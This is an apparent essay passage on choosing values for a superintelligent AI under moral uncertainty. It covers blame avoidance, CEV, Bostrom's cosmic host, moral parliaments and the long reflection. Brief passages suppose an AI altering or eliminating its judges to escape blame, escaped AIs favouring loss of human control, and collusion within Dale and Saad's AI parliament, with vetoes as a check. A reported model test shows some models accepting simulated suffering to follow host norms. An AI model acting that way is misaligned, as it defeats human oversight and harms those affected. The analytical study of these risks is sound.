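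Online participants rated on a seven-point scale how good the person would be as a friend, a spouse, a boss and a political leader. The table shows how much higher or lower they rated someone who favoured the strangers than someone who favoured the relative. The three studies had 192, 953 and 485 participants, and about half of those in the second and third read stories of this kind.

| Role | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
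| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friend | −1.05 | −0.61 | −0.51 |
| Spouse | −1.19 | −0.70 | −0.79 |
| Boss | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.36 |
| Political leader | +0.60 | +0.38 | +0.01 |

Participants thought an impartial person would make a worse friend or spouse, but a slightly better political leader in two studies and an equally good one in the third. They didn't judge her less moral in any study. Someone who sets the goal for everyone's future is more like a political leader than a spouse, so they may be able to avoid blame without favouring their own family or nation.

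Participants were much harsher about harming one person to save several. Those who read about pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five workers, or injecting lab assistants with unknown substances to find out which was a vaccine, gave people who approved lower ratings in all four roles, including political leader. If the pattern extends to value targets, judges may accept an impartial target that gives everyone a good life but condemn one that converts us all into something more efficient at producing pleasure.

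Neither the survey of managers nor these experiments covered the choice of ultimate values. The managers were choosing candidates and suppliers, and they generally thought they knew what was best for the organisation. Participants in the experiments judged help for a handful of families, not choices that could affect the next billion years. The research shows that people often give up what they think best in order to avoid blame, and that the same conduct attracts different amounts of blame in different roles, but it doesn't measure how large either effect would be for someone choosing a value target.

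### Why a target that nobody condemns can still be poor

A target that no judge would condemn would amount to a guarantee if every plausible view of value had a judge who condemned exactly the outcomes that weren't good enough on that view. Real judges differ from these in two important ways.

First, some plausible views have few or no supporters. For example, few people on Earth believe that alien forms of experience are immensely valuable, so a chooser who cares only about real critics can ignore that view.

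Second, people blame a chooser more for causing harm than for missing value. Everett and colleagues mention research on omission bias, our tendency to judge a harmful act more severely than a failure to help. A future that scores 0.05 on some view may be pleasant for everyone in it, and nobody there can point to a wrong they have suffered. The people who could have had far better lives don't exist, so they can't complain. The chooser could therefore escape all blame while missing 95% of the feasible value.

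A chooser who cared only about avoiding blame could also change the judges. She might fill the future with people designed to admire her, or leave no one capable of judging her. Either would reduce her expected blame to almost nothing. A machine with the goal "do what nobody will condemn" might do the same, so its designers would have to specify the judges in advance and prevent the machine from altering them.

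### Not being a jerk

Yudkowsky's case for counting everyone's extrapolated wishes relies on an informal standard of decent behaviour. In Arbital's example, a builder argues that any goal he gives the machine comes from him, so every goal is equally selfish and he may as well declare himself God-Emperor of the Universe. The reply is that doing so would make him a jerk, and that he should ask what would be the "least jerky" thing to do.

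The standard rules out several targets. If the builder gives everyone a volcano lair because he thinks volcano lairs are neat, he is being a jerk to anyone who doesn't want one, even though he isn't being selfish. If he gives people exactly what they ask for, some will hurt themselves with foolish wishes. If he extrapolates only his friends' values, he is being a jerk to everyone else. Arbital concludes that doing what everyone would agree on after extrapolation is about the least jerky option.

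This is a good answer to the would-be God-Emperor. All his options come from him, but that doesn't make them all equally selfish. The standard concerns how he treats people, though, and is little guide to how good the resulting future will be. A builder who treats everyone impeccably could still carry out a shared wish that turns out to be a terrible mistake.

Arbital says the programmers want to be fair, not be jerks, and not start fights over who rules the world. This combines at least three reasons for counting someone, which are easier to tell apart if we ask how much weight each would give to different people.

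- Fairness gives a member of an uncontacted tribe as much weight as a billionaire.
- Keeping the peace gives weight to those who could obstruct the project. The billionaire would get a lot and the tribe nothing.
- Self-protection gives weight to those whose condemnation the builders fear. A famous critic with no money or army might get more than either.

Giving everyone alive equal weight therefore fits fairness much better than it fits the other two reasons. The case for counting only the living is weaker.

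### Who is left out when only accusers count

Arbital leaves animals out partly because they may want appalling things and don't contribute to the project. It admits that neither reason applies well to the dead. The mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote about superintelligent machines in the 1960s, did contribute, and dead humans are less likely than any other excluded group to have alien wishes.

The remaining reasons for starting with only the living are that they are a simple group to settle on, that they can vote to include the dead, and that Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us". Arbital makes a similar point about intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe, who aren't here to protest or withdraw their political support.

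The line about Szilard is partly a joke, but its serious point is that people who want to avoid a conflict need an agreement among those who could start one. But a person's inability to complain isn't a reason to think leaving him out is fair. If it were, the builders could also fairly ignore anyone they had silenced.

To its credit, Arbital doesn't apply the principle consistently. The count includes infants, uncontacted tribes and people in cryonic storage, none of whom can vote for or against anything. One reason it gives is that their relatives might take offence, which again appeals to possible accusers. But it also gives two reasons that don't depend on anyone's ability to protest: ignoring powerless living people seems more jerkish than ignoring the dead, and these people will live in the future that the machine creates.

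The fact that someone will live in the future is a good reason to count them, but it also applies to animals alive today, children born next year and any digital minds the machine creates. Counting those who don't exist yet is difficult in practice, because the choice of target will affect which of them ever exist. That difficulty doesn't arise for animals that are already alive.

Under a defensive target, people who can't accuse the builders must rely on those who can. An ancient Greek project that counted everyone able to cause trouble would have included citizens and perhaps the king of Persia. It would have had little reason to include slaves unless they seemed likely to revolt. The citizens might have freed the slaves after enough reflection, but the slaves would have had no say if the citizens chose not to.

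The peacekeeping reason is also temporary, because the builders need other people's cooperation only until the machine is running. After that, nobody can stop them. If they counted people only to keep the peace, they would have no further reason to honour the agreement. They could solve this problem in advance by giving the machine a goal they can't change, but any mistake in the goal would then be permanent.

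### Defensibility as a check on self-serving choices

Fear of blame can also improve a choice. The invented example used the chooser's own estimates of value as the standard, so any departure from them counted as a loss. But if her values are bad, departing from them may lead to a better outcome. We would want Yudkowsky's imagined al-Qaeda programmers to worry about what the rest of the world would say, because they might then choose a target that let other people live as they liked.

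Asking how a choice would look to others is useful for decent people too. Someone who plans to leave a galaxy to her own descendants may find plenty of reasons why they deserve it. She will probably have more trouble explaining those reasons to a stranger, and may then realize they were excuses. She can use this test even under deep uncertainty because it doesn't require her to know which values are correct.

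Whether the test helps depends on what the judges examine. If they look only at results, they may blame someone who made a sensible choice and was unlucky. Artinger and colleagues recommend that organisations reward good decision processes rather than results, because managers can't control outcomes. In their survey, teams that treated failure as something to learn from made fewer defensive decisions (a correlation of −0.31), although they couldn't establish from this that the attitude to failure was the cause. If a chooser expected judges to ask whether she had considered the evidence and consulted those affected, she would have less reason to abandon the target she thought best.

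Marx-Fleck and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who feel more accountable may concentrate on protecting themselves and perform worse. So the chooser shouldn't make avoiding blame her goal. She could instead rule out targets that she couldn't justify to any reasonable critic, then choose the best of the rest.

A filter has the same weakness as the trade-off if all the critics come from one group. She can widen the group by imagining what a chicken, a digital mind or someone born in the year 3000 would say in her place. In the invented example, adding the beings who couldn't protest reversed the verdict. But she has to decide which imaginary critics to admit and what they would object to. A critic who speaks for paperclips would condemn everything she could do, and she will exclude him because she already thinks his view implausible. She can therefore use defensibility to check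 whether she is favouring herself, but not to decide which views are worth defending against.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

Once the machine is running, nobody on Earth may be able to punish whoever chose its values. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) considers judges who might still have that power. He calls them the cosmic host, meaning the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale of existence. They could be civilisations that span galaxies, superintelligent machines, gods, or, if we live in a computer simulation, whoever runs it.

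He thinks a host probably exists, because it could exist in several ways. The universe may be infinite, or large enough to make other advanced civilisations very likely. Some physical theories imply a vast number of universes. If we live in a simulation, it has at least one simulator. A god of the kind many religions describe would also qualify.

The members of the host might have norms, much as countries have the Geneva Conventions. Advanced civilisations may develop similar values, or trade and negotiate with one another. Bostrom thinks even civilisations that never meet could coordinate if each predicts what the others will do and acts accordingly. He allows that the members may instead work at cross-purposes.

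The host could influence what we do even if it cannot reach our part of the universe. Suppose we care about how happy people are everywhere. A distant civilisation could treat its own people better or worse depending on how it predicts we will behave. If we realise this, we have a reason to behave as it would like.

Bostrom concludes that any superintelligence we build should become a "good cosmic citizen" that respects the host's norms and contributes to the wider community. It might be free to use some resources for its own purposes, but it wouldn't decide how large its share was or how much its wishes counted. Votes might go to persons, civilisations or even units of energy, and Bostrom says we shouldn't insist on the rule that seems fairest to us.

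### Prudence and morality

His prudential reason for obeying the host is that the host may affect our interests. A chooser who obeys only for this reason has a defensive target, which is to avoid condemnation by a judge far more powerful than any on Earth.

The moral reasons don't depend on fear. Morality may partly consist of the host's norms, or of an improved version of them. On that view, a machine that followed the norms would be doing what is right. But if actual norms settled what was right, cruelty would be right whenever the host agreed on it, which is hard to believe. An improved version might exclude cruelty, but somebody would have to say what counts as an improvement, which is the same problem designers face when they extrapolate human wishes.

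We may also owe the host some deference even if its norms don't define morality. Bostrom compares us to someone who shares a sleeping compartment with passengers who all want the window open. She may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if she is strong enough to keep it shut. Similarly, a guest should usually follow the rules of the house, and a new immigrant should obey laws she thinks are mildly harmful.

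These examples are convincing because the sacrifice is small and the other people have said what they want. The host hasn't told us anything, and it might want us to give up most of what we value. An immigrant's duty to obey a mildly harmful law doesn't extend to a law that requires her to hurt children.

Bostrom's third moral reason is that the host may know more about morality than we do. Its members would be far ahead of us in nearly every other subject, so he asks why our troubled species should be better at finding moral truths. This reason doesn't depend on avoiding blame, and it is the most promising of his reasons for a chooser who wants to get things right. It holds only if there are moral truths and civilisations get better at finding them as they advance. The second condition may fail if success in competition determines which civilisations survive, because the host could then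 know a great deal about power without knowing much about what is good.

Someone who obeys only for prudential reasons, and not for moral ones, could also fail the host's test. Bostrom suggests that the host may examine how we reached our decision as well as the decision itself, and adds that "game theory may be morally suspect."

### Norms that we cannot know, or should not follow

We may be able to learn the host's opinions only through our own thinking. Bostrom suggests imagining how a question would look to observers with a different culture or evolutionary history, and keeping resources in reserve until we learn more. He admits that the norms might also require something of us now.

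A powerful judge gives us no guidance if we don't know what it wants. Suppose one possible host condemns civilisations that settle other galaxies, and another condemns those that leave galaxies unused just as severely. If the first has probability r and the second 1 − r, then

expected blame for settling = r

expected blame for staying at home = 1 − r

The chooser can reduce her expected blame only if she knows whether r is above or below one half. Making both hosts a thousand times more powerful would raise the stakes but would not help her choose.

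The prudential argument also depends on five claims all being true. A host must exist, care about what we do, have reasonably consistent norms and be able to affect something that matters to us, and we or our machines must be able to discover what it wants. If each claim had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be about 17%. That is too high to ignore, but the figure is only illustrative, and the last claim may be much less likely than 70%.

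Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than we are at working out the norms. The chooser could therefore tell it to find out what the host wants and do that. It would even shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist. The chooser has to commit before she knows the result, just as she would if she told it to do whatever is morally right.

The result might be bad even if the machine gets the norms exactly right. Bostrom considers the possibility that most civilisations lose control of their AIs, and that the AIs which escape tend to have the same goal. These AIs could make up most of the host, and they might prefer that we lose control of our AIs too, because that would help them pursue their goal. If the goal were making something like paperclips, a perfectly good cosmic citizen would help fill the universe with paperclips.

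A kinder host might leave us a share of the universe. Bostrom thinks human values are fairly easy to satisfy, since most of us would prefer the certain use of one galaxy to a 1% chance of using a hundred. But on a linear view, as with his plan to set aside the Milky Way, almost all the value would depend on what happened in the other galaxies. Obeying the host therefore doesn't guarantee a good outcome unless its norms happen to be good on every plausible view.

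Guesses about the host could also influence urgent decisions. Bostrom tentatively argues that the host may want us to build superintelligence and may dislike delays that make it much more likely we never do, though he says he hasn't tried to cover every relevant consideration. A chooser who hurried because of an imagined judge would expose everyone to real risks for the sake of preferences nobody has confirmed.

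### Testing language models on the idea

In early 2026, an exploratory project tested how language models respond to the idea of a cosmic host. It gave them 30 scenarios based on science fiction, fantasy and myth. Each scenario offered answers that put human welfare, the reduction of suffering or the host's norms first. The models answered with and without a written "constitution" in the prompt that told them how confident to be that a host exists.

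Without a constitution, Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's norms in 18% of cases. The rate was 3–7% for two of Anthropic's Claude Opus models and 0–11% for two of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. A constitution expressing 90% confidence in a host raised Gemini's rate to 35%, but raised the rate for the newer Claude model, Opus 4.6, by only 3 percentage points.

Another constitution left out aliens and simulations, and had the models choose as if they were setting a policy for many similar agents. It raised Gemini's figure by 25 points, more than the constitution about the host did. This might mean that Gemini was responding to the reasoning about coordination, not just to talk of aliens. But the second constitution also left out a strict priority on preventing severe suffering, which could also explain the difference.

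Most of these results come from only three runs, and language models wrote the scenarios. The models also learned from human writing, so even unanimous support for the host would not be evidence of what distant civilisations want. The tests mainly show how much a model's answers depend on its training and its prompt.

In one scenario, putting the host first meant accepting intense suffering among trillions of simulated beings. Several models did so without a constitution, but chose to prevent the suffering when they had the constitution that expressed 90% confidence in a host. That constitution also prioritized preventing severe suffering, and this outweighed its advice to cooperate with the host. Designers who add such a limit to a deferential machine are deciding for themselves which of the host's norms it should refuse to follow.

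## Dividing weight among value views

Someone who can't tell which value view is right could give some weight to each, hoping that the mixture will avoid the worst errors of any single view. Investors unsure which company will do well similarly buy shares in several.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a method called maximising expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. The chooser gives each view i a probability pᵢ, puts the views' verdicts on a common scale, and picks the option A with the highest

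EC(A) = p₁ × CW₁(A) + p₂ × CW₂(A) + …

where CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on view i.

MacAskill and colleagues argue against the simpler rule of following the most probable view with the example of Susan, who thinks it equally likely that chimpanzees' welfare matters a lot and that it doesn't matter at all. Option A is fine if chimpanzees don't matter and extremely wrong if they do. Option C is the reverse, and option B is slightly wrong either way. If we score a slight wrong at −1 and an extreme wrong at −100, A and C each have an expected score of −50 and B has −1, so Susan should choose B even though she is certain that it is slightly wrong.

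Following the most probable view also makes the choice depend on how finely we divide the views. Suppose someone gives utilitarianism 60% and a view that forbids killing 40%. She then notices that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different forms and gives each 30%. The view that forbids killing is now the most probable, though she has learned nothing that bears on her choice.

The main argument for expected choiceworthiness is an analogy with uncertainty about facts. Suppose Sophie is sure she shouldn't eat a chicken if chickens are persons, but she doesn't know whether they are. She may not know whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about what makes something a person. It would be odd if she had to settle that before deciding what to eat, so MacAskill and colleagues think one method should cover both kinds of doubt.

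They assume that she has definite probabilities. If her probabilities are vague, they think she should do whatever is right when probabilities about facts are vague. So on their view, what a chooser who is deeply uncertain about values should do depends on the unresolved debate about how to choose with a set of probability functions.

Maximising a probability-weighted sum of the views' scores doesn't always divide resources among them. Suppose three views have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, and each scores an outcome by the share of resources that goes to its favoured use. The sum is highest when the first view gets everything, even though that view is 60% likely to be wrong. If each score is instead the square root of the share, the best division is about 46%, 36% and 18%, and the scores are 0.68, 0.60 and 0.43. Maximising the sum spreads resources only when the first resources a view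 receives add more to its score than later ones.

### Three views and two gambles

Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much depends on the common scale. They use the same three utilitarian views, each with a probability of one third, on which common-sense utopia scored 0.53 on average. They then add a score for the worst feasible future.

| Outcome | No bounds on value | Bounds above and below | Bound above only |
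| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The chooser then compares two gambles. The safety-focused option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future.

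| Option | No bounds on value | Bounds above and below | Bound above only | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety-focused | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Upside-focused | 0.60 | 0.60 | −999.3 | −333 |

The upside-focused option looks far worse than extinction almost entirely because of the view on which value has an upper bound but no lower bound. On the other two views, it scores 0.60 on average, while the safety-focused option scores 0.41. Someone who split her remaining probability equally between those two views would prefer the upside-focused option only if she gave the view with no lower bound a probability of less than about 1 in 5,300.

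If the chooser were certain to hit her target, she would face no dilemma in this example, because one future in the table is best on all three views. But she would still need a common scale whenever the views disagreed about which future was best.

### Changing the scale

A view's ranking of gambles stays the same if we multiply all its scores by ten or add a constant to them, so the view itself doesn't determine how large its unit is compared to another view's. Fixing extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 is one way to choose the units.

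Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this makes a view's weight depend on the size of the universe. When astronomers found that we could affect far more of the universe than they had thought, anyone who kept the best feasible future at 1 on an unbounded view would have had to shrink that view's other scores. The view would then have had less than a billionth of its earlier weight in decisions about outcomes of a fixed size.

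Another method is to normalise by variance. We choose a probability distribution over outcomes and divide each view's scores by their standard deviation under that distribution. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that this makes the two gambles almost equally attractive, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead.

An invented distribution gives the same result. Suppose the best future has a probability of 10%, common-sense utopia 45%, extinction 44.5% and the worst future 0.5%. With the score for extinction kept at 0, the safety-focused option averages 0.65 and the upside-focused option 0.64. If we raise the probability of the worst future to 1% and lower that of extinction to 44%, the averages become 0.63 and 0.74. The ranking changes because a higher chance of the worst future makes the scores on the third view vary more, so we divide them by a larger number.

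Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare views in pairs. Suffering counts without limit on both the unbounded view and the view bounded only above, so it is natural to assume that the worst future is equally bad on both. To match them, we multiply every score on the unbounded view by 10,000. The two bounded views have the same upper limit on good futures, so we can leave their scores as they are. The best future now scores 10,000 on the unbounded view, and the upside-focused option wins easily.

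| How we set the scale | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 on every view | 0.53 | −333 |
| Equal variance, with a 0.5% chance of the worst future | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Comparison in pairs | 167 | 1,667 |

The rows use different units, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The probabilities of the views and of the outcomes under each option are the same throughout. Moorhouse and MacAskill draw no strong conclusion about which method is right, but they think the more plausible ones give unbounded views more influence over choices between good futures. If so, someone who weighs the views still faces the narrow targets that unbounded views imply.

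### Why no scale is neutral

We could try to find a shared unit in something the views agree about. MacAskill and colleagues try this with utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off. In their example, each year of life adds one unit of wellbeing, and prioritarians take the square root of a person's lifetime wellbeing.

Suppose a drug would give a 16-year-old nine more years. The gain is 9 for a utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 for a prioritarian. If we assume that saving this life is equally important on both views, one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. For a 64-year-old, the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so the same assumption makes one prioritarian unit equal to about 16.5 utilitarian ones. The exchange rate is different for every age.

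The choice of unit can settle a question in advance. If we assume that total and average utilitarianism agree about the stakes in a world with one person, total utilitarianism will outweigh average utilitarianism on nearly every real question about population, since one more life barely changes an average over billions. If we assume they agree in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism will nearly always outweigh total utilitarianism.

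When views really have no common scale, MacAskill and colleagues recommend equalising their variance, because they think this gives each view an equal say in proportion to its probability. They accept that nobody can be unfair to a theory. Equal say is therefore a rule for reaching a decision and doesn't show how much is at stake.

The rule also doesn't specify which options to measure the variance over. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, built a system that combined the scores of three language models trained on examples of utilitarian, duty-based and virtue-based judgments. They found it hard to pick a representative set of options, so they used only those under consideration. When there are only two options, dividing by the standard deviation turns any difference between them into 2. A view on which they differ by 0.001 then counts as much as one on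 which they differ by 1,000, even if the first difference is trivial and the second is catastrophic.

If we don't equalise the stakes, views with very high stakes can determine the choice even when we think they're unlikely. Doug, another character in *Moral Uncertainty*, could save ten lives by telling a lie. He gives 1% probability to a view on which lying is infinitely worse than letting people die. If this view and utilitarianism agree on the value of saving a life, the lie has an infinitely bad expected score, and the same would be true at any probability above zero.

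MacAskill and colleagues reply that uncertainty about facts causes the same trouble, since there is some chance that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven. That is true, but it gives us no more reason to trust the weighted sum in Doug's case. They also point out that the two views might agree on how bad lying is, in which case saving a life would matter very little on the absolutist view. If Doug gives this second scale at least one ninety-ninth of the probability he gives the absolutist view, he should lie. His decision then depends on how probable he thinks a scale is, and it's hard to see what evidence he could have for that.

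### A parliament of views

Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote on what to do. He described the model as a kind of metaphor and "a bit under-determined", and later philosophers have tried to supply the missing rules.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, use the Nash bargaining solution, a standard way to predict or recommend a deal. Let dᵢ be the score on view i if the delegates fail to agree. They then choose the outcome that maximises

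(V₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (V₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

from those that leave no view below its own d. Multiplying every score on one view by ten, including its d, multiplies the whole product by a constant and so leaves the choice unchanged. The delegates therefore need no common scale. In the earlier example of three views that score outcomes by their share of resources, with each d at 0, they would divide the resources 40%, 35% and 25%, while the weighted sum would give everything to the first view.

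Delegates can also gain by trading votes. If one view treats space settlement as vital and animal welfare as minor, while another does the opposite, each delegate can concede the issue that matters less to her. The trade doesn't require comparing how much settlement matters on the first view with how much animal welfare matters on the second.

But a parliament without a common scale can't account for a real difference in stakes when its delegates have nothing to trade. In a case from MacAskill and colleagues, option A is permissible and option B slightly wrong on a view with a probability of 51%, while B is permissible and A gravely wrong on a view with a probability of 49%. Most of us would choose B. If each delegate's fallback is the option she likes less, the Nash bargaining solution is a lottery with a 51% chance of A.

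The result also depends on the fallback. Suppose two equally probable views divide a stock of resources, and each view's score is the share it receives. If both would get nothing without an agreement, they split the stock equally. If the first would get 0.4 and the second nothing, the first ends up with 0.7 and the second with 0.3. The choice of fallback therefore settles much of the outcome before bargaining starts. Cederborg noticed that a random dictator is a particularly dangerous fallback because it rewards delegates who want to do harm.

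The voting rule matters too. Under majority rule, a view with 51% of the delegates never has to bargain. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) prefer proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning, so views with few delegates have some bargaining power. They also point out that other methods of handling moral uncertainty can be described as parliaments with different rules. This suggests that using a parliament doesn't let the chooser avoid the disagreement between those methods, because she has to pick one when she sets the rules.

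### Dale and Saad's parliament of AIs

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, propose a parliament of actual AI systems. They worry that a powerful AI might be convinced by arguments that natural selection shaped our values without regard to whether those values were correct, and then drop the values its designers gave it.

They would therefore give power only to a group of AIs with different outlooks, and let the group act only when most or all of its members agree. The members vote on actions and needn't agree on which values are right. In a toy example, the designers take three copies of GPT-4 and train one to reason as a utilitarian, one as a deontologist (who believes in moral duties and prohibitions) and one as a defender of common-sense morality. They then show all three invented evidence that we believe early death is bad only because we evolved to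 believe it. The members vote on whether to kill a hypothetical person in return for a slightly larger budget. If the rules require consensus, a single vote against prevents the killing.

The protection depends on the members making different mistakes. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly voting yes and their errors are independent, all three will do so 0.1% of the time. If they share the same flaw, that could rise to as much as 10%. Copies of one model may well share flaws, even if they are trained differently. Dale and Saad suggest also varying the members' design and training data.

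Letting the members debate and make deals would make their decisions easier for humans to follow, but it could lead to groupthink or collusion. Dale and Saad consider having the members reason separately, limiting their terms, erasing their memories and giving humans a veto. Their parliament doesn't rely on bargaining, so it gives up the gains that delegates can make by trading votes.

The design assumes that doing nothing for a while is safer than doing the wrong thing. Dale and Saad admit that this assumption fails in combat or on a motorway, and that a large parliament that needed consensus might never act. The proposal makes sense for preventing sudden disasters. But as a value target, a parliament that blocks every controversial action would leave the future to whatever happens without its intervention. On many views, that could miss most of the feasible value.

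### Trade between people with different values

One chooser can divide weight among the views she finds plausible, and people who each hold a single view can make deals with each other. In an example from Forethought, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it.

Deals of this kind could be worth far more in a very rich future. Trade could produce the division described earlier, with a utopia close to home and the other galaxies going to supporters of a linear view. This could happen even if those supporters began with very little power, because everyone else would have hardly any use for the galaxies they gave up. People could also trade because they care about different places, or because they differ in patience or attitude to risk. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to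 help by finding deals and making contracts that nobody can break.

Two groups can sometimes both do better by sharing resources than by dividing them. Suppose one group values only bliss and the other mainly values wisdom. If they divide the resources equally, each scores 0.5. If they can instead build a society whose members are both blissful and wise, and this gives each group 80% of what it could have achieved with all the resources, each scores 0.8.

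Such hybrids are less likely when both groups hold linear views. The best use of resources on each view may be very specific, so something halfway between the two might be worth little on either. Groups whose values look similar can gain the least from a deal. Forethought gives the example of two people who both care most about worship but believe in different gods, and who could each strike a better deal with an environmentalist than with each other.

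If linear views gain little from trade, the correct view's score depends on how many resources its supporters start with. Forethought guesses that altruists are about ten times as common among people with linear preferences, who want resources without limit, as in the whole population. If 1% of all people are altruists, then about 10% of people with linear preferences are. Even if people with linear preferences divide nearly all the resources equally and all the altruists among them hold the correct view, that view scores only about 0.1. The real figure would probably be lower because altruists disagree with each other.

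Trade also requires that somebody with resources holds the correct view, which is less likely if only a few people have power. A majority could also ban the goods that a minority values most. Timing also matters because people with modest wants might accept little in a deal today. Once they are rich enough to have satisfied those wants, their remaining wants may have no limit, and they will demand much more.

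### How threats can cancel the gains

In the earlier example, Alice threatened to mistreat animals unless Bob gave her resources. A threat like this differs from an ordinary offer because Bob would be better off if Alice had never been there, whether or not he gives in. The same technology that makes contracts unbreakable could make her threat more credible.

A small amount of deliberate harm can do great damage. Let t be the share of resources that people use to carry out threats, and suppose that on some linear view each unit of resources spent this way does k times as much harm as a unit does good elsewhere. If people use everything else perfectly, then

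V = (1 − t) − k × t

When k is 1, the future stays mostly-great until t reaches 25%. When k is 100, it stops being mostly-great once t reaches about 0.5%, and at 1% it is no better than extinction.

Forethought considers what trade would achieve on different views if people carried out enough threats to use a small but meaningful share of resources.

| If this view is correct | With some threats carried out | With none carried out |
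| --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded above, goods and bads counted jointly, bads not weighted heavily | Mostly-great future likely | Likely |
| Bounded above, goods and bads counted jointly, bads weighted heavily | Unlikely | Likely |
| Bounded above, goods and bads counted separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| Unbounded and linear | Unlikely, unless it can share resources with other views | Unlikely, with the same exception |

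These are judgments about very speculative futures, and Forethought says it hasn't studied threats in much depth. Few people have written publicly about threats, partly because discussing them may make them more common. Even so, the table gives a good reason to put a lot of resources into preventing threats before relying on trade. A law against threats would have to be accepted by those who expect to gain from them, and Forethought doubts that they would accept it.

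A single chooser who sets the whole target doesn't face this problem in the same way, because she can divide the resources without any bargaining. The problem returns if her target creates groups with different values and leaves them free to threaten one another.

### What hedging can secure

Views that are easy to satisfy take the fewest resources to protect. Suppose nine views each need only 0.1% of the resources to reach a near-perfect score, while a tenth is linear. The chooser can satisfy all nine and still leave 99.1% for the linear view. Maximizing a weighted sum might not produce this split if the linear view had high enough stakes, so she may do better to set the nine small shares aside first. She then has a guarantee for all ten views, unless one of them counts another's use of resources as a serious harm.

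With more linear views, however, each with its own best use for the same resources, no division gives more than two of them a score of 0.5. A parliament that divides resources in proportion to probability would give a view with a 5% probability a score of about 0.05. That may be a sensible way to treat a view that is probably wrong, but if the view turns out to be right, the chooser has missed about 95% of the feasible value.

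The chooser can lower her standard and ask only that the outcome not be worse than extinction on any plausible view. Hedging often achieves this, but even a small share can be too much when one view's ideal is an atrocity on another view. If a view with a 5% probability approves of torturing heretics, giving it 5% of the galaxies could ruin the future on most of the other views. The chooser would have to refuse it a share or forbid certain uses, and a rule for dividing weight doesn't specify which uses to forbid.

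Views that nobody has thought of get no weight. The chooser could hold back some resources for views that people discover later, but she would need to decide who may release those resources and on what grounds.

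## Leaving the target open for later correction

A chooser could hold back all of the resources for later discoveries, rather than only a share, and fix no final target until people understand value better. Her main aim would be to avoid lock-in, a choice of values that later generations cannot undo. She would still be choosing a value target, because a procedure such as "let people work it out first" also counts as one.

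One way to leave the target open is the long reflection. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's proposal that once humanity is safe from extinction and similar disasters, we should take our time to decide which future would be best. Ord has written of a reflection lasting centuries or more, and MacAskill of one lasting perhaps a million years. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker quotes an interview in which MacAskill imagines 10 billion people debating these matters for 10,000 years.

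MacAskill has since proposed a broader idea, the viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as a society that hasn't reached its final form but is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody knows yet what that future will be. MacAskill compares it to a good education, which is useful to a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life. He suggests that a viatopia would have material abundance, scientific knowledge, little risk of catastrophe and ways to avoid war. It would also keep many futures possible and organise debate so that better arguments win over time.

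Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, thinks the word "reflection" wrongly suggests that we only need more time. In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), he lists flaws that more thinking may not fix: we are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy and don't realise how bad, we care enormously about status, and flattery or a plausible argument can easily lead us astray. While our moral uncertainty is this high, he recommends building up generally useful resources, avoiding moral catastrophes and preventing anyone from derailing the slow progress people have been making.

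| Version | What stays open | Who decides when to stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long reflection | Radical choices, such as building superintelligence or settling the galaxy | Nobody in particular, since Ord wants no formal structure |
| Viatopia | A wide range of futures, though superintelligence may already exist | Whatever collective procedure the society has designed |
| Dai's self-correction | All uses of extremely powerful technology | Nobody he names; people must first be able to justify reshaping the universe |

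Viatopia comes closest to guaranteeing a good outcome, but only because its definition requires a society to be on track for one. A chooser can't aim at viatopia without knowing which societies qualify. She can aim at the items on MacAskill's list, which he calls provisional, but a society could have all of them and still go wrong.

### What an option is worth

Economists have a way to price the ability to wait. *Option value*, an introductory guide, takes an example from a 1994 book by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. A firm can build a factory for $1,600 that makes one widget a year, starting at once. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to either $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there for good. The interest rate is 10%, so $200 a year forever, starting next year, is worth $2,000 today. Building now is therefore worth

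−1,600 + 200 + 2,000 = $600

If the firm waits a year, it can build only if the price has risen:

½ × (300/0.10 − 1,600/1.1) = $773

The firm should be willing to pay up to $173 for the ability to wait.

Now suppose the choice is reversible, because the firm could sell the factory back next year for the full $1,600 if the price fell. Building now would then be worth

−1,600 + 200 + ½ × 3,000 + ½ × 1,600/1.1 = $827

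This beats waiting by about $55. Waiting pays in the original example only because the firm can't undo its decision.

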